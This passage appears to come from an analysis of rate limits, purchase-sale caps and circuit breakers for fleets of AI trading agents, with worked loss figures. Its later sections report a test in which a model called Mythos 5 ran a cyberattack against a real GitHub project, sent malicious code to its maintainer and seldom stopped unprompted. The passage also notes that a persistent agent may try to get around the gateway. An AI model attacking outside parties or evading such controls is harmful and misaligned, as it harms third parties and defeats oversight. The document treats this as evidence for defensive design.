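| Fleet cap per hour | Bad orders if every agent fails | Greatest loss | Good orders refused in a busy hour |
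|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $2 million | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | $1 million | 0 |
| 300 | 300 | $600,000 | 200 |
| 150 | 150 | $300,000 | 350 |

As with any shared limit, a smaller fault can also use up the cap. With a cap of 300, 60 faulty agents would be enough to stop the other 140 for the rest of the hour.

The firm can reduce this conflict by capping the difference between purchases and sales. If the 500 good orders are 270 purchases and 230 sales, the difference is 40, and a cap of 100 would allow them all unless the running difference passed 100. If the difference starts at zero, the faulty price feed could cause at most 100 purchases, worth $200,000. This cap would wrongly stop the agents when they all have good reason to sell, for example after bad news about a company, so the gateway should hold the extra orders for a person to review. The firm still needs a cap on the total, in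 case a fault makes the agents alternate between buying and selling.

A new model or prompt should go to a few agents first. If it makes the first ten agents all fail, they can send 50 bad orders an hour, worth $100,000.

### Protection against error or against a hostile agent

It is reasonable to see rate limits and circuit breakers mainly as protection against error, because a faulty agent often repeats itself and repetition is easy to count. Fairly good evidence supports this view. The endless loops that Hou and colleagues found, Khan's cases of overspending and Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trades all happened without an attacker, and a working cap on the right total would have limited the damage in each case.

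An agent that an attacker has hijacked, or whose own aims conflict with the firm's, could deliberately take the most harmful permitted action first. A rate limit would not prevent that action.

Limits can still give people time to intervene if each action can do only limited harm. The trading agent's token bucket makes it take ten minutes to place $30,000 of orders, and someone might notice and stop it in that time. Without a limit, an agent that placed one order a second would need only 15 seconds.

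The replays of the July incident suggest that somebody would have to intervene. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic found that placing a warning in the model's notes beforehand cut the share of replays in which the attack began from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers showed it evidence that the developers were real. In the original incident, a cap on total running time ended the session, but the malicious code had already gone to the maintainer.

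Other models may behave differently. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0–13% of similar replays. In the simulated test with 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles when it didn't complete an attack, whereas several newer models mostly cited harm or the scope of the task. Mythos 5's result supports putting obstacles outside the agent, but the obstacles tested were not rate limits, and a persistent agent may look for a way around the gateway.

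This evidence doesn't show how often a business agent would turn hostile. The July test was a hacking challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. After its own four incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found no other case as severe.

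Nobody has measured how long a rate limit delays a hostile agent, so the case for using one to slow an agent down rests on arithmetic and on evidence that some models don't stop by themselves. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The same reasoning applies to a firm that can't predict what its agents will do.

The extra time also helps only if someone is watching. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, but that alert came on 28 July, and the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July.
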